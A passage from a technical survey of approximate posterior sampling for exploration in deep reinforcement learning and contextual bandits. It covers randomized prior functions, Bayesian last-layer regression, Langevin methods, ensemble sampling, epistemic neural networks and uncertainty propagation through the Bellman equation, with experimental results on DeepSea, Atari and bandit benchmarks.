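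With σ² = λ = 1 and 100 payoffs that are all zero, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.10, whereas bootstrap resampling gives 0. For an action with no observed payoffs, the standard deviation is 1 and comes entirely from θ̃. The same calculation works for a vector of parameters, with matrices in place of n/σ² and 1/λ. Writing θ = θ̃ + δ leads to prior functions, because the penalty then applies only to the size of δ, and the model is the sum of a fixed random function and a trained one.

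In a deep network the result is no longer exact, so Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer tested it on the task now known as DeepSea. The agent starts at the top left of an N × N grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The only reward, of 1, is at the bottom right, and the agent must move right at every step to reach it. The action that moves the agent right varies randomly from cell to cell, as in the randomized chain task. Until the agent finds the reward, the penalty makes the correct action look worse in its data.

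With 20 small networks and grids of up to N = 60, only the ensemble with prior functions kept solving the task as the grid grew, and its learning time increased roughly as N³. Pulling each member's weights toward random starting values helped little, even though this is equivalent to using prior functions in the linear case. This is probably because a network has so many weights that restraining them hardly restrains its output. In a task where the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, with a penalty for every movement, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive total reward.

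### Bayesian regression on the last layer

An ensemble multiplies the number of networks. Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar's Bayesian deep Q-network (BDQN) avoids this by treating only the last layer as uncertain. That layer is linear, so the action value is Q(s,a) = φ(s)ᵀwₐ, where φ(s) is a vector of 512 features that the earlier layers compute and wₐ is a vector of weights for action a. If the features are taken as given, Bayesian linear regression gives an exact Gaussian posterior for wₐ with

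Covₐ = (ΦₐΦₐᵀ/σ_ε² + I/σ²)⁻¹ and mean Covₐ Φₐ yₐ/σ_ε²

Φₐ contains the features of the stored states in which the agent took action a, yₐ contains the training targets, σ_ε² is the noise variance, σ² is the prior variance, and I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of 1/A above. At regular intervals, the agent draws a wₐ for each action, then acts greedily on these samples. It occasionally updates the posterior, which requires inverting a 512 × 512 matrix and takes less than a second, so the method takes about as much computation as double DQN.

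Across 15 Atari games, BDQN's median improvement in score over double DQN was 300%. In Amidar, BDQN scored 5,520 and double DQN 990, while in Alien the two were nearly level at 3,000 and 2,900. Part of the difference comes from measuring the scores during training, while the double DQN agent was still making random moves. In Pong, double DQN scored 18.8 under those conditions but 21, the maximum, once its ε was close to zero.

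These results did not carry over to DeepSea. In tests by Vashishtha with N = 20, BDQN never found the reward in 10,000 episodes and did no better than plain DQN. BDQN gives an action value the variance φ(s)ᵀ Covₐ φ(s), which depends on features that ordinary training has shaped only on visited states. Suppose there is one feature, with prior and noise variances of 1, and the agent has taken an action 1,000 times in states where the feature equals 1. The weight then has a standard deviation of 0.03. If the network assigns a feature of 1 to a state the agent has never seen, the value there gets the same small standard deviation, and if it assigns 0, the standard deviation is 0. The features also change with every gradient step, so they drift away from the ones used to compute the covariance until it is next updated.

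### Noisy gradient steps

Langevin Monte Carlo turns ordinary training into a sampling procedure by adding noise to every gradient step. If L(w) is the loss summed over all the data, the update is

w ← w − τ∇L(w) + √(2τ/β) ξ

where τ is the step size, ξ is standard Gaussian noise, and β controls how strong the noise is. Gradient descent would settle at a minimum. With the noise, the parameters keep wandering, and over a long run with small steps they visit each value of w with a frequency proportional to exp(−βL(w)). If β = 1 and L includes the right noise variance and a term for the prior, that is the posterior.

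For the mean of a bandit action, the loss is L(w) = Σ(yᵢ − w)²/(2s²), and its curvature is n/s². The wandering parameter then has the correct variance, s²/n, around the average payoff. Duplicating the data doubles L and halves the variance, so the method passes the test that dropout fails. Dropout fails because its training minimizes an average over the data, which duplication leaves unchanged, whereas L is a sum.

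With finite steps, the variance in this example is s²/n divided by 1 − τn/(2s²), so the spread is too wide, and once τ exceeds 2s²/n the process diverges. The step size therefore has to shrink as data accumulate. Successive values of w are also close to one another, so an agent needs many updates to get a roughly independent draw.

Dwaracherla and Van Roy (2020), in *Langevin DQN*, applied the idea to deep Q-learning. Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, combined it with Adam, an optimizer that adapts each parameter's step size, and reported that it performed similarly to or better than leading deep-RL agents on several hard-exploration Atari games. The approach is attractive because the agent needs only one network and no Gaussian approximation of the posterior.

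*More Efficient Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Sampling* (Ishfaq, Tan and colleagues, 2024) adds momentum and a "Feel-Good" term. Momentum helps the parameters move around faster (the "underdamped" version). The Feel-Good term subtracts a multiple of max Q(s₁,a) from the loss, where s₁ is the first state of the episode. This shifts the distribution toward parameters that predict a high return from s₁, so the agent samples from an optimistic version of the posterior.

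For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in d known features, they proved that regret grows at most as d·H^1.5·√T, up to logarithmic factors, where H is the episode length and T is the total number of steps. The bound for the earlier Langevin method had d^1.5 in place of d, which is 10 times larger when d = 100. The number of gradient evaluations needed for the guarantee grows with the square of the number of episodes, or with the cube without momentum. The deep-RL versions used far fewer, making four updates per draw on chains and one on Atari.

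On chains of 25, 50, 75 and 100 states, the agent with momentum and the Feel-Good term averaged close to the maximum return of 10 over 20 runs at every length. The returns of DQN, Bootstrapped DQN and the earlier Langevin agent fell sharply as the chain grew. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, only about 900 episodes on the longest chain. Moving right is always correct in this task, so it is an easier test than scrambled tasks such as DeepSea.

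The new agents were competitive with established ones in eight hard Atari games, with 50 million frames and five runs each. Ishfaq and colleagues single out Gravitar and Venture as the games where sampling helped. The settings need careful tuning, as performance in Alien collapsed when the friction coefficient, which governs the momentum, was very high or very low.

### One network, reweighted data and invented transitions

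The randomness in Vashishtha's DP-DQN comes from the training data. The argument is that training on the full distribution that generates an agent's data would settle the network's parameters, so the agent is uncertain about them only because it has not seen that distribution. It can therefore sample parameters by drawing a plausible data distribution and training a network on it. The prior over data distributions is a Dirichlet process, whose draws are themselves distributions made up of randomly weighted points. After the agent has collected data, a draw mixes randomly weighted real transitions with invented ones from the prior.

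In each episode of DeepSea, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It invents 50 transitions. The states, actions and next states are uniformly random, the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and no transition ends the episode. Each gets a random weight.
2. It starts from the previous episode's network and takes a number of gradient steps equal to half the episode length. Each step uses a fresh batch of real transitions with random weights, together with the invented ones.
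3. At each of these steps it also draws the share of the total weight that goes to the invented transitions. The average share is (α + 1)/(α + 1 + n), where α = 3 and n measures how much the agent has learned so far.
4. It freezes the network and acts greedily on it for the whole episode.

If n were the number of stored transitions, 100,000 of them would cut the share of invented data to 0.004%, leaving the agent with real data that consists almost entirely of failures. DP-DQN instead increases n by at most 1 per batch, in proportion to how badly the network predicted that batch, so repeated failures that the network already predicts well add almost nothing. Vashishtha justifies this by arguing that thousands of near-identical failures carry little information, but it means that the network is not an exact posterior draw. The limited number of gradient steps is a further approximation.

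The main test was DeepSea with N = 20, with 10 runs of 10,000 episodes for each agent and a hidden layer of 20 units in each network:

| Agent | Episodes to converge | Time per step | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Never found the reward | 0.38 ms | 16,204 |
| BDQN | Never found the reward | 0.65 ms | 16,284 |
| Ensemble of 20 with prior functions | 5,210 ± 604 | 1.05 ms | 486,120 |
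| DP-DQN | 602 ± 104 | 0.43 ms | 16,204 |

DP-DQN found the reward in all 10 runs, after 397 episodes on average. It took about 5 seconds of total computing time to converge, compared with 103 seconds for the ensemble. Most of that difference came from needing fewer episodes, since each step was only 2.4 times as fast. Without the invented transitions, DP-DQN also failed in every run because of the zero-reward problem.

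The invented rewards are deliberately optimistic. They average 0.5 per step, while the true penalty for a correct move at N = 20 is 0.0005, so untried actions look far better than tried ones. When Vashishtha replaced them with rewards from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, DP-DQN never solved the task. Using the largest of ten such draws, which averages 1.54, restored success in every run. On a smaller grid, invented rewards with a mean of −1 made the agent avoid the correct path altogether.

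The result therefore shows that optimism about untried actions, held steady for a whole episode, solves DeepSea efficiently. It is weaker evidence about whether the network's spread resembles a posterior. The ensemble's optimism came instead from having many prior functions. They were positive as often as negative, but with 20 of them, at least one was likely to be strongly positive in any given state.

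A regression test that Vashishtha offers as evidence of good uncertainty estimates has the same limitation. The training data lay on a ring, and a good method should be uncertain in the empty middle. On a scale where 0 means the sampled networks agree, DP-DQN's underlying method scored 1.41 in the middle and 0.18 on the ring. The ensemble with prior functions scored 0.54 and 0.14, and dropout scored 0.36 and 0.16. But the invented targets had a standard deviation of 1.5, and networks that reproduced that spread would score 1.63, so the high score in the middle comes largely from the spread the designer chose.

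Results on other tasks in the same study were more mixed. In a chain with a small decoy reward at the start, DP-DQN found the goal in the first episode, but the invented rewards there averaged 1 for the correct action and 0 for the other, so the prior already favored the correct action. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, DP-DQN needed 16.8 episodes and Bootstrapped DQN needed 15. In RiverSwim, where the agent swims against a random current, DP-DQN needed 27.4 episodes, compared with 44 for DQN and 7 for posterior sampling with an explicit model of the environment.

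## What bandit experiments show about approximate posteriors

In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about its situation, called the context, then chooses an action and receives one reward. Its action does not affect the next context. This makes contextual bandits a cleaner test of parameter sampling than deep Q-learning. A deep Q-network trains on targets that contain its own estimates, so a poor score may come from a poor posterior, errors in the targets or a failure to carry out a long plan. In a bandit, the targets are real rewards and the agent does not need to plan ahead. If two agents use the same network and differ only in how they sample its parameters, any difference in regret comes from the approximate posterior.

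### The 2018 comparison

In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) compared about fifty variants of Thompson sampling and simpler rules on bandits built from eight real data sets: Mushroom, Statlog, Covertype, Financial, Jester, Adult, Census and Song. A labeled data set becomes a bandit if the agent sees an example's features, picks a label as its action, and learns only the reward for that label.

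All the neural agents used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and by default they trained for 20 or 100 batches after every 20 decisions. Most methods came in three versions, one with settings the researchers guessed and two tuned on Mushroom or Statlog. Each agent ran 50 times on reshuffled data. The table shows the mean rank across problems, where lower is better, and the regret of the untuned version as a percentage of a random agent's regret.

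| Method | Mean rank, untuned | Mean rank, best version | Statlog | Covertype | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior of a linear model | 13.9 | 13.9 | 7.3% | 34.0% | 5.7% |
| Bayesian regression on a network's last layer | 22.0 | 17.4 | 0.9% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Ensemble of networks | 22.4 | 22.4 | 0.7% | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 23.6 | 23.2 | 2.1% | 27.4% | 12.4% |
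| Greedy network | 28.7 | 28.7 | 2.9% | 27.7% | 12.7% |
| Dropout | 30.5 | 20.3 | 2.4% | 30.7% | 17.6% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 39.8 | 34.4 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 22.6% |

Bayes by Backprop is a form of variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian and trains the means and variances by gradient descent.

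The linear model ranked best, although its result on Statlog shows that it could not represent the nonlinear problems well. It updated its posterior exactly after every reward, while the networks needed time to train. The epsilon-greedy network ranked close to the ensemble and to last-layer regression, so these data sets tested prediction more than exploration. Riquelme and colleagues concluded that the randomness of gradient descent often provided enough exploration by itself.

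### The Wheel problem

"Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown" introduced the Wheel problem to test exploration directly. Each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. Action 1 gives a reward of about 1.2 everywhere. The other four give about 1.0, except beyond radius δ, where one of them, depending on the quadrant, gives about 50.

The parameter δ controls the difficulty. Every agent began by trying each action three times, which gives 12 tries of the four actions that can yield a reward of 50. With δ = 0.5, three quarters of contexts fall in the outer ring, and the chance that at least one of these tries yields 50 is 92%. With δ = 0.99, only 2% of contexts fall there, and the chance drops to 6%. An agent that has seen only rewards near 1.0 and 1.2 must keep trying actions that look slightly worse to find the reward of 50. If it settles on action 1, it loses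 48.8 in every context in the ring, which for δ = 0.99 averages almost 1 per round.

Last-layer regression was probably the best method here, with almost an order of magnitude less regret than the greedy network. The ensemble did about as badly as the greedy network. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that its members mostly agreed because the large rewards were so rare, a problem that fixed random prior functions address. Untuned dropout did worse than the greedy network. Dropout tuned on Mushroom did better than the greedy network but was still not competitive with the best methods. No agent used dropout only in training, so any gain from dropout on the real data might have come from better learning instead of better exploration.

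### Why last-layer regression beat Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop may have failed because it ignores correlations between weights. Suppose an action's value is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the prior and noise variances are 1, and the agent has tried the action 100 times, always in the context (1, 1). The data determine the sum of the weights but not each weight separately. In that context, the value has a standard deviation of 0.10 under the exact posterior.

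There are two ways to approximate this posterior with independent weights. Keeping each weight's variance and dropping the covariance gives a standard deviation of 1.0, which is ten times too wide. Keeping the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix, as the best possible solution for Bayes by Backprop would, gives 0.14, which is about right. But this approximation is far too confident in the context (1, −1), which the agent has never seen. It still gives 0.14 there, while the exact value is 1.41.

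On Covertype, linear models that kept only the posterior variances had 95% of a random agent's regret. Models that kept only the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix had 34%, the same as with the corresponding exact posterior, so ignoring correlations in this second way did little harm on these data.

Riquelme and colleagues then ran Bayes by Backprop on a linear model, for which the best solution with independent weights has a formula. More training between decisions helped, but Bayes by Backprop never matched that solution, and the amount of training mattered far more than the difference between that solution and the exact posterior. The main problem was therefore incomplete training. In supervised learning, a network can train until its uncertainty estimates settle, but a bandit agent must act before then, and its actions determine what data it gets next.

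Last-layer regression avoids this because it computes the uncertainty exactly, given the network's features. The same idea did badly on DeepSea, probably because the agent there sees distant states only if it explores well. In a contextual bandit, contexts from every region keep arriving whatever the agent does, so the network can learn useful features for all of them.

### When a small error gives linear regret

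A good approximation at every step might seem to guarantee low regret. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, proved that it does not. They measured the error between the posterior Π and the approximation Q with the α-divergence:

D_α(Π, Q) = (1 − ∫ π(m)^α q(m)^(1−α) dm) / (α(1 − α))

Here π and q are the densities of Π and Q, and m is the vector of mean payoffs. As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Π, Q), the average of log(π/q) under the posterior. As α approaches 0, it becomes KL(Q, Π), the average of log(q/π) under the approximation.

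If α is positive, the divergence allows too much exploration. Let action 1 be the better of two actions. Phan and colleagues construct Q by dividing the posterior density by a number r > 1 wherever action 1 has the higher mean and moving the removed probability to the region where action 2 has the higher mean. KL(Π, Q) is then at most ln r, yet the agent picks action 2 with probability at least 1 − 1/r in every round. With an error of ln r = 0.1, this lower bound is 9.5%. If the gap between the actions is 0.5, the agent loses about 480 in expected reward over 10,000 rounds, while exact Thompson sampling in the earlier Gaussian example loses roughly 37. More data does not help, because the divergence hardly penalizes probability placed where the posterior has almost none.

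If α is less than 1, an approximation can have a small α-divergence from the posterior and still explore too little. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 that action 2 is better, but action 1 is actually better. Let Q be the posterior Π restricted to the cases where action 2 is better. An agent that samples from Q always picks action 2, and KL(Q, Π) is initially only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105. If learning the mean of action 2 reveals nothing about the gap between the two actions, the posterior probability that action 2 is better stays at 0.9. The error therefore stays at 0.105, and the agent never learns that action 1 is better.

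These are worst cases. Phan and colleagues claim only that approximate Thompson sampling can fail even when the divergence is a small constant, not that it always fails. The form of the error matters as well as its size. Guo and colleagues showed that Thompson sampling still has logarithmic regret when it samples from a Gaussian posterior with four times the correct variance, although for two actions KL(Π, Q) is then 0.64, over six times the error in the first example.

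Forced exploration can repair the second kind of failure. At round t the agent picks a uniformly random action with probability p_t and otherwise samples from Q. Regret is then sublinear under these conditions:

- The probability p_t goes to zero, but its sum over all rounds is infinite, as with p_t = 1/t. The agent then tries every action infinitely often, at a vanishing cost per round.
- The error has a bound in an α-divergence with α ≤ 0, which includes KL(Q, Π). The bound can be a large constant.
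- The model meets certain regularity conditions. Independent Gaussian priors with Gaussian payoffs of known variance are sufficient, as are some one-parameter families with bounded parameters.

The random actions make the true posterior concentrate on the best action, and a bound on KL(Q, Π) then makes Q concentrate there too, though possibly slowly. With a bound of 1, Q may still give the wrong actions a probability of almost 10% when the posterior gives them one in a million, and about 4% when the posterior gives them one in a trillion. The theorem gives no rate for the regret. When α > 0, forced exploration does not help, because sampling from the approximation keeps selecting wrong actions even after the posterior has concentrated.

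Simulations showed the same asymmetry. On a bandit with 50 actions and 3,000 rounds, Phan and colleagues set p_t = 50/t, which forced about 250 random choices. This lowered the regret of both variational inference and an ensemble of five models. On a two-action problem, forced exploration did not help an approximation whose standard deviation was 4.5 times too large, since that agent was already exploring too much.

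### How many models an ensemble needs

*Ensemble Sampling* (Lu and Van Roy, 2017) studies a bandit version of the ensemble approach. In each round, the agent picks one of M models at random and takes that model's best action. Each model starts from a random draw from the prior and trains on rewards with added noise, which gives exact posterior samples in the linear Gaussian case if the actions are fixed in advance. But the agent uses the models to choose the actions that generate their training data, so the models do not remain independent draws.

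In a bandit with 100 actions whose mean rewards came from a single artificial neuron, an ensemble of 10 models had lower regret than the best-tuned epsilon-greedy agent, and an ensemble of 50 reduced regret by orders of magnitude. With a two-layer network, a moderately sized ensemble did better than both epsilon-greedy and dropout, and dropout seemed to do worse than epsilon-greedy.

Lu and Van Roy also published a proof that a linear bandit needs a number of models that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Qin, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling*, found a mistake in its last step. The proof compares the ensemble's choices with those that exact Thompson sampling would make given the ensemble's history. It then treats the regret of the latter choices as the regret of Thompson sampling, which would have collected a different history. In the under-exploration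 example above, an exact posterior computed from the stuck agent's data still favors action 2 with probability 0.9 after any number of rounds. An agent that had used Thompson sampling from the start would have tried action 1 about once in ten rounds and soon learned that it was better.

The error also affects the ensemble example in Phan and colleagues' paper, and Qin and colleagues attribute the sublinear regret in that example mainly to forced exploration. Qin and colleagues' own proof bounds the average regret over problems drawn from the prior without comparing two histories. The bound has one term equal to the known bound for Thompson sampling and another that sums, over all rounds, the distance between the agent's action probabilities and the posterior probability that each action is best.

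With K actions in d dimensions and T rounds, the bound for an ensemble of M models matches the bound for Thompson sampling once M reaches about KT/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 100 actions in 10 dimensions and 10,000 rounds, this is 100,000 models, or ten per round. No practical ensemble is that large, so the proof did not explain why ensembles of 10 worked.

Later proofs need far fewer models. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) proved a regret bound for small ensembles, but with an extra factor of the ensemble size. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) removed this factor and showed that about d log T models achieve regret of order d^1.5·√T, the same order as Thompson sampling. *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang, 2026) reduced the number to about d log d + d log log T by refreshing the ensemble only when the data have changed substantially.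 Ignoring constants, the two formulas give about 92 and 45 models for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

All these proofs are for linear bandits, where an agent can sample from the exact posterior and doesn't need an ensemble. For neural networks, the evidence is still experimental, and it suggests that the number of networks in the ensemble is not the main limit. When Riquelme and colleagues tuned their ensembles, the best versions had only two or three networks.

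### Joint predictions across actions

An approximate posterior can have the right uncertainty for every action and still lead to bad choices. Suppose the payoffs of two actions share an unknown component with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent knows that action 1 pays 0.5 more. Thompson sampling with the correct posterior adds the same draw of this component to both values, so it always picks action 1. If it instead draws the two values independently, with the same standard deviations, it picks the worse action 36% of the time.

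A marginal prediction covers one outcome, and a joint prediction covers several outcomes together. Only the joint prediction shows which uncertainties the outcomes share. *From Predictions to Decisions*, the source of the earlier coin example, also proves that accurate joint predictions are enough for a variant of Thompson sampling to be near-optimal in multi-armed bandits.

Epistemic neural networks are designed to make good joint predictions. Their output f(x, z) depends on the input x and on a random index z. The agent draws z once and uses the same value for every action, so each draw gives one consistent set of values. An ensemble is a special case in which z is the number of a member. The epinet, a cheaper design that *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tested, adds a small network to an ordinary one:

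f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the ordinary network's prediction and φ(x) its internal features. The small network σ has a trainable part and a fixed random part, and the fixed part acts like a prior function.

The experiments compared six designs on synthetic classification problems, then used them in a bandit with 1,000 actions and rewards of 0 or 1 over 50,000 rounds. Most designs, including dropout, made marginal predictions about as good as those of a plain network, but their joint predictions differed considerably. Performance in the bandit was correlated with the quality of the joint predictions (0.73) but not with that of the marginal predictions (−0.01). The epinet had the lowest regret and needed orders of magnitude less computation than a large ensemble.

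The correlation comes from only six designs, and the researchers had tuned those designs on prediction problems that used the same kind of random network as the bandit's rewards. But the pattern also held on a separate suite of reinforcement learning tasks, where only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large DeepSea problems.

### Langevin sampling and pretrained networks

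In a bandit, every new reward changes the posterior, so earlier Langevin methods ran a new series of noisy gradient steps in each round and had to store past rewards. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a single noisy step per reward, with a step size proportional to 1/n after n tries of an action. For Gaussian payoffs, the estimate is roughly a noisy running average. Before each decision, the agent draws a value for each action around this estimate with variance 1/(τn), where τ controls exploration. If τ = 1/s², where s² is the reward variance, the variance of the draw is s²/n, the same as that of an average of n rewards.

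The method's regret provably grows as √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, for K actions with suitably smooth, single-peaked reward distributions. In simulations with Gaussian rewards and a gap of 0.1, the method had lower final regret than the standard baselines with both 10 and 50 actions. These agents first tried each action several times and averaged the gradient over several recent rewards. Values of around 20 worked well for both numbers. Regret grew almost linearly if either number was too small or τ was too large. The method does not yet cover contextual bandits.

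Anand and Liaw (2025), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits*, tested Langevin and related samplers on eleven contextual problems, some of them with neural networks. They mainly examined whether it helps to add the Feel-Good term, which favors parameters that predict high rewards. In theory, the term reduces worst-case regret over T rounds in a d-dimensional linear bandit from order d^1.5·√T to d√T. In their experiments, it generally helped in linear and logistic bandits. With neural networks, it tended to do worse than plain Thompson sampling, and in several cases its performance collapsed. They found that a larger Feel-Good bonus helps when the posterior samples are accurate but hurts when sampling noise dominates.

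This supports the 2018 finding that methods which work with a good posterior can fail with the rough one available for a network. It also suggests that more optimism, which helped a lot on DeepSea, does not always make up for a poor posterior.

Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, avoid the problem of unfinished training by not training during the bandit. They use a network pretrained on a wide variety of synthetic data sets, which takes the agent's data and predicts the next reward in a single pass. Sampling directly from this prediction would be combined sampling. Tan and colleagues instead estimate the uncertainty about the mean from how much the network's predicted mean changed as data accumulated, whereas Cai and colleagues generated hundreds of rewards to average out the noise.

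The agent predicts the mean from only the first 2, 4, 8, … data points. If the prediction changes by D between the first t and the first t′ points, then D² · t·t′/(t′ − t) is an estimate of a variance V. The agent averages these estimates to get V, then draws the action's value from a Gaussian with variance V/n, where n is the number of points used in the latest prediction. If the prediction is a plain average of payoffs with noise of standard deviation s, D has variance s²(1/t − 1/t′), so V is s² on average and the draw has the correct variance of s²/n. With 1,000 data points, this takes 9 predictions instead of 1,000.

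PFN-TS had the best average rank on nonlinear synthetic problems and on bandits made from classification data, and it matched linear Thompson sampling on linear problems. Its regret guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The bound multiplies an error in the action probabilities at round t by T − t + 1, because one different choice can change all the later data. If the error stays constant across rounds, this term grows as T² and the bound guarantees nothing, which is consistent with Phan and colleagues' result.

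The guarantee also applies only to the version that treats each action separately. When one model covers all the actions, PFN-TS still draws their values independently, which ignores any uncertainty the actions share, so Tan and colleagues call this version a heuristic.

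## Carrying parameter uncertainty back through the Bellman equation

Ordinary bootstrapping treats the next state's estimated value as known, so an agent can become sure of Q(s,a) without having explored what comes after s. To avoid this, the agent has to pass its parameter uncertainty back through the Bellman equation along with the values.

### Local and global uncertainty

*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) described this problem. For every state and action, the agent stored a joint distribution over the mean and variance of the return. One parameter of this distribution, λ, works as a count of the observations behind the mean, because the uncertainty about the mean is roughly the variance of the return divided by λ. The agent could choose actions by Thompson sampling over the means, which the paper called Q-value sampling.

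The agent never observes a whole return, only a reward and the next state. The simplest update rule, moment updating, fills in the rest with the agent's current distribution for the return from the next state, then counts the result as one real observation. Uncertainty about the return from the next state therefore raises the estimated variance of the whole return instead of the uncertainty about its mean. As a result, the agent becomes sure of the mean too quickly and may settle on a poor strategy.

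Moment updating conflates local and global uncertainty, which the agent needs to keep separate. Local uncertainty is how poorly the data at a state and action determine the value estimate when the next state's value is taken as given. Global uncertainty also includes uncertainty about everything that follows. Visiting the state reduces only the local part.

Dearden and colleagues' more cautious rule, mixture updating, computes the posterior for each possible value of the next return and averages these posteriors. Suppose s₁ always leads to s₂ without reward, and the agent learns nothing more about s₂. After 100 visits to s₁, moment updating has raised λ by 100, while under mixture updating λ grows roughly with the square root of the number of visits and reaches only about 12. But the uncertainty about s₁ still shrinks towards zero, when it should level off at a value set by the uncertainty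 about s₂. This happens because each visit mixes in a new possible return from s₂, as if the errors in successive targets were unrelated, although they all come from the same unknown value of s₂.

The experimental results were mixed. In a maze with 264 states, where the agent had to collect flags before reaching a goal, mixture updating roughly doubled the reward of an agent that chose actions by their estimated value of information, from 403 to 818 over the first 20,000 steps. It did not help Q-value sampling, which earned 133 with moment updating and 128 with mixture updating, while Boltzmann exploration earned 195. Q-value sampling drew new values at every step, so it would have struggled to follow a long plan with either update rule.

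### The two-state example

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* isolates the error in a two-state system. State s₁ leads to s₂ without reward, and the agent's posterior for V(s₂), the value of s₂, is N(0,1). Since V(s₁) = γV(s₂), the correct posterior for V(s₁) has a standard deviation of γ.

Now suppose the agent represents V(s₁) by a Gaussian X with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and fits it to the target γY, where Y is a draw of V(s₂). If the draws of X and Y are independent, the expected squared error is

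E[(X − γY)²] = μ² + σ² + γ²

The γ² term is the variance of the target, which X cannot change. The error is smallest at μ = 0 and σ = 0, so the agent ends up certain about s₁. More computing power or data would not fix this, because the loss is wrong even when it is minimized exactly. Most methods that applied variational inference to deep Q-learning at the time used this loss, including those based on dropout.

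Letting X and Y vary together fixes this. If X = kY, the expected error becomes (k − γ)², which is zero at k = γ, where X has the correct standard deviation. The spread then persists over many steps. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps between the first state and the unexplored one, the standard deviation at the first state should be 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

An ensemble carries parameter uncertainty back through the Bellman equation if each member trains on its own target. Suppose s₁ leads to s₂ with zero reward, γ = 0.9, and four members estimate V(s₂) at −1.3, −0.3, 0.4 and 1.2. After training, their estimates of V(s₁) are −1.17, −0.27, 0.36 and 1.08, which have 0.9 times the spread. If they all trained on the average target instead, each would estimate V(s₁) at 0. This is why Bootstrapped DQN gives each head its own target network. If the agent has no data at s₂, the spread there comes from random starting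 weights or fixed prior functions.

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, found that shared targets can cause a worse problem than erasing the ensemble's spread. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed data set and should avoid uncertain actions, so it values an action at the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. Many algorithms use this cautious value in a target that all members share.

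With independent targets, each ensemble member passes its own errors back, and the agent measures the spread at the end. With a shared target, the agent measures the spread at each state and then passes the penalties back. Some of the weights on these errors can be negative because the network generalizes between states. Suppose an action's value depends on two independent errors, with standard deviations 0.2 and 1 and weights 1 and −0.6. Independent targets give a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.63, which lowers the value by that amount. Shared targets give a penalty of 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which raises the value by 0.4 even though the penalty is meant to lower it.

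Ghasemipour and colleagues generated 1,000 small random problems with linear models, discarded those in which training could diverge, and found 221 in which the shared target produced such a bonus. Their algorithm, which gives each ensemble member a separate network and target, beat the best earlier methods by a wide margin on difficult maze tasks. Ensemble designs from supervised learning that need less computation did not match it on those tasks.

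### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent can also pass the variance back directly, without an ensemble. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, start from a posterior over the environment's mean rewards and transition probabilities. Drawing one environment from this posterior and solving the Bellman equation for a fixed policy gives one draw of Q(s,a). They proved that the variance of these draws is never larger than the solution u of

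u(s,a) = ν(s,a) + γ² E[u(s′,a′)]

The average is over next states, using the posterior mean of the transition probabilities, and over the policy's next actions. The factor is γ² because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The proof omits discounting and assumes that rewards are bounded and that the agent never revisits a state within an episode.

The term ν is the local uncertainty:

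ν(s,a) = var(mean reward) + Q_max² Σ var(P(s′))/E(P(s′))

Here P(s′) is the unknown probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over next states, and Q_max is the largest possible action value. In the two-state example, the agent knows the reward and the transition, so ν(s₁) = 0 and u(s₁) = γ², which gives the correct standard deviation of γ.

u is generally too large, partly because the formula for ν includes uncertainty about which state comes next, even if all the possible next states are worth the same. Under standard priors, ν is at most (σ_r² + Q_max²|S|)/n after n visits, where σ_r² is the reward variance and |S| is the number of possible next states. With σ_r = 1, Q_max = 10, four next states and 100 visits, this bound is about 4, or a standard deviation of 2, and almost all of it comes from uncertainty about the next state.

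The other reason is that the equation averages the variances of the next states' values. Suppose the agent moves to one of two states, each with known probability ½, and their values have independent N(0,1) posteriors. Ignoring discounting, the value of moving is the average of the two values, which has variance ½, but the equation gives 1.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, derived an equation that gives the variance exactly for environments without repeated states in which the transitions from different states are independent. It has the same recursive form but, for known rewards, a different local term:

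u(s) = Var[V̄(s′)] − E[Var(V(s′))]

V̄ is the posterior mean of the value. The variance in the first term is over next states under the average transition probabilities. In the second term, the agent computes the variance over next states within each plausible environment, then averages over environments. Subtracting this average removes the part of the spread due to chance.

In the example with two next states, both posterior means are 0, so the first term is 0. The second term is E[(V₁ − V₂)²/4] = ½, so the local term is −½. Adding the average next variance of 1 gives the correct ½. The local term is negative because it corrects for averaging the next-state variances.

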